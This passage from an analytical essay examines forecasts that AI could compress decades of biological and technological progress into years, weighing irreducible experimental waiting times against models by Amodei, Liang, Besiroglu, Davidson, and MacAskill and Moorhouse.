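| Biological, physical and chemical time | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality and supply of data | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Need for humans to be accountable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adaptation of institutions and regulators | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
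| Scientists' ability to absorb the results | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Need for humans to set the direction | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers disagreed about biological time as a constraint on research, and as a group they rated it no higher than shortages of data. They worried more about whether scientists could keep up with the results, though that might matter less if AI systems could build on new findings before people understand them.

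The researchers' comments suggest that they had different kinds of waiting in mind. One researcher's study had to measure an effect three months after an intervention. That wait is irreducible as long as the study measures the three-month effect, and it would be 4% of a project of average length. Another said that taking blood from 200 people needs a definite amount of time. Taking a single sample can't be made much faster, but more clinics could see more of the 200 people at once. A third described a project that spent 12 months on experiments optimising the wrong thing, which better judgement might have avoided.

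Answers from eight researchers can help identify obstacles that a model has overlooked, but they can't show how large those obstacles are. Four of the eight rated biological time as major or crucial. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be consistent with about 16% to 84% of all such researchers agreeing. They weren't a random sample, because all eight had published in leading journals, and the questionnaire therefore missed projects that failed. Half had published in immunology or allergy journals. The researchers also saw the 25-fold and 100-fold figures before judging them. They had to imagine a world in which everyone already used extremely capable AI, and one expected to be wrong about most of the answers.

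The experts agreed more about experiments, where seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speedup was too high. They couldn't give their own estimates on the answer scale. If experiments could go only five times as fast, the average project with a quarter of its experimental time fixed would go 8.5 times as fast instead of 12.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, counted from when AI becomes about as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei, a former biologist, calls the estimate a guess.

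Amodei's estimate rests on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, arguably drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, with little money and years after they became possible. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be a general tool for editing genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

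Amodei expects at least a tenfold acceleration but doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. A single year would leave little time to repeat a failed animal experiment or redesign a new microscope. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. He therefore seems to have in mind a minimum delay rather than a maximum rate of progress. Researchers need a certain number of rounds of experiments to learn what they can't deduce, and each round takes a certain time, but they can do a huge amount of work in each one.

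Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because measuring a small benefit takes a large study. He thinks highly effective drugs could take about a year each. If a cure needed ten drugs, each building on the last, they would take about a century at today's speed and a decade at a year each, which matches his tenfold estimate.

The drug timeline in the section on observed waiting times is less encouraging, because an average drug had about 29 months of biological waiting, which leaves room for only four successive drugs in a decade. Amodei's forecast therefore needs either treatments whose benefits appear quickly or cures that take only a few tries. He expects a few tries to be enough, and hopes that better animal tests and simulations will reduce the number. Ageing is especially hard. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within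 his five to ten years without knowing it, because the studies would not have run long enough.

### Where a 10% share came from

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers an explanation for Amodei's number. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the one before, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold. A century of progress would then take ten years.

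Liang set the share of research that can't be compressed at 10% to match Amodei's forecast and didn't measure it. The same method would give 20% for a forecast of a fivefold speedup and 5% for a twentyfold one. The 10% matches the forecast only if routine work takes no time. Liang describes a tenfold speedup of routine work as plausible, but if 10% of research can't be compressed, that would make science only 5.3 times as fast, and a century of progress would take 19 years.

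Amodei's forecast also fits poorly with a fixed serial share. A 10% share would limit the speedup to tenfold, but Amodei said "at least" tenfold. With that share, 1,000 years of progress would take at least 100 years, but Amodei considers that much progress possible in five to ten years.

The share doesn't measure calendar time either. Liang models a person directing AI agents through a long list of decisions, some of which are too new for the agents to make reliably. The person has to specify what is wanted, check the work and correct mistakes, so human effort grows in proportion to the task's size. Liang deliberately leaves out laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which would add delay.

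Liang also points out that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a human researcher could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. The 10% would then shrink to 0.1% of the original time, while a two-year trial would still take two years. This argument may help us think about how much human direction AI needs, but it is no evidence of what share of research time is irreducible.

### How far side-by-side tests can replace successive ones

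Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about bottlenecks in invention for two separate reasons, and only one of them concerns time.

The first is about work that machines can't do. Clancy describes a simple model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which every invention requires many tasks, all of which are necessary. If machines take over half the tasks, invention doesn't speed up until the people who did them move to the other half, and then it goes twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year but inventions also become 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same pace. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when US growth stayed at about 2% a year despite a great deal of automation.

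Besiroglu replies that AI could automate many tasks in quick succession, and that the supply of digital workers could grow much faster than the human workforce. He thinks output could rise by a factor of 10 to 100 even if 25% of tasks always required people. To rule out explosive growth, Clancy would need to show that AI will remain unable to do a large share of tasks, or that automation will take around a century. But the 25% refers to tasks that only people can do, not to waits that extra workers can't shorten.

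The second disagreement is about whether researchers can run tests at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose engineers want to find the highest safe setting out of 1,024. If they run one test at a time and halve the range after each result, they need ten rounds. The table shows how many tests they would need to finish in fewer rounds.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
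| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Halving the time takes only 50% more tests, but finishing in one round takes 102 times as many. This tradeoff favours the view of Besiroglu, who imagines a world where 1,000 times as much thought goes into research and experiments can be wasted. He also expects better experimental design to make each test more informative.

The example assumes that the engineers already know all the possible answers. Clancy's objection is stronger when a failed experiment reveals something nobody had thought to test, because more tests of the old ideas wouldn't have found it. Most research probably involves both situations, and neither debater estimates the proportions. Given the conflicting evidence, Besiroglu considers any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% reasonable.

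### Doing without human trials

Davidson accepts that human trials and manufacturing would delay the benefits of advanced AI, but thinks the benefits could still arrive very early. In his illustrative example, people would find a cure for cancer in 2200 without advanced AI. If AI that could match human experts arrived in 2035, the cure might reach patients by 2040, even with years of trials. A five-year delay can be a serious problem for patients, but it is small compared with the 160 years saved.

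He also suggests that AI might remove the need for the trials by developing extremely reliable methods of showing that a drug works without testing it on people. Regulators could then change their rules, or patients could buy the drug in countries that already allowed it.

This saves time only if someone first shows that the new method is reliable. Researchers could check its predictions against old trials without waiting for new results, although a system that had learned from those trials might appear more accurate than it was. They could also check its predictions against the trials that finish each year. Both checks work best for drugs similar to existing ones. For a new kind of treatment, or a side effect that takes ten years to appear, the first convincing check might take years. Davidson's reply is therefore more persuasive for familiar kinds of drugs than for new ones.

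### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This forecast covers technology in general, whereas Amodei's is about biology.

They start with a standard equation for how research effort, S, improves the level of technology, A:

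growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

The constant α sets the overall pace. The exponent of 0.75 means doubling research effort makes progress only 68% faster, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. The −2.4 means ideas become harder to find as technology improves. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that is roughly a 600-fold increase.

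In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. The equation gives more than 300 years of progress for this growth. But the equation includes only thinking, so they consider the objection that research also needs equipment and experiments.

They reply that slow fields don't prevent fast average progress. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. They also expect AI to plan experiments very carefully, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. High returns would also encourage people to build more laboratories. To be cautious, they suppose that physical limits raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the increase they project.

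The result depends heavily on how easily thought can replace equipment. Their version of the equation with physical inputs gives those inputs a 30% share and assumes an elasticity of one, so enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. Benjamin Jones mostly uses an elasticity of 0.5 for research. With that value in the CES formula, if laboratories didn't expand at all, unlimited thinking would raise research effort at most 3.3-fold and make progress about 2.5 times as fast. Achieving a century of progress in a decade would then require many more laboratories and robots, as well as AI researchers.

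MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a version in which extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining work has to happen in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't become harder to find. The 10,000-fold increase from their cautious estimate makes progress about eight times as fast, and a tenfold speedup would need an increase of around 160,000-fold. They concede in a footnote that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

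They are less worried about fixed lags. A lag of a few years between research effort and its results would delay the fast decade but not prevent it. That is reasonable unless each important discovery depends on the results of the one before.

### How much waiting the forecasts allow

If a tenfold acceleration came only from finishing the same sequence of research sooner, at most 10% of the time that sequence takes now could be irreducible. The last column of the table applies this calculation where possible. It gives the largest irreducible share consistent with each forecast, so it isn't evidence that the forecast is right.

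| Source | Quantity estimated | Figure | Basis | Implied elapsed-time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebenstreit and colleagues, worked example | Speedup of a three-year project | 10-fold | Literature review and an assumed three-month wait | 8%, by assumption |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues, questionnaire | Importance of biological time limits | Major or crucial for 4 of 8 | Researchers' opinions | None |
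| Amodei | Speed of progress in biology | At least 10-fold | Personal judgement | At most 10% |
| Liang | Share of scientific work that is serial insight | 10% | Chosen to match Amodei's forecast | None, because physical waiting is left out |
| Clancy and Besiroglu | Chance of explosive growth | 10–20% (Clancy), 65% (Besiroglu) | History, growth models and judgement | None |
| Davidson | Arrival of a cancer cure after AI in 2035 | 2040 instead of 2200 | Illustration | At most 3% |
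| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Speed of technological progress | At least 10-fold | Growth model and projected AI effort | At most 10% on average |

The rough estimate for an average drug was 23%, well above 10%. If that is about right, AI can't make a chain of average drugs, each depending on the last, arrive ten times as fast unless it also changes how researchers test them. It could still help companies develop ten times as many unrelated drugs at once, if they could find enough patients. Amodei might count that as a tenfold acceleration, even though each drug would still take years.
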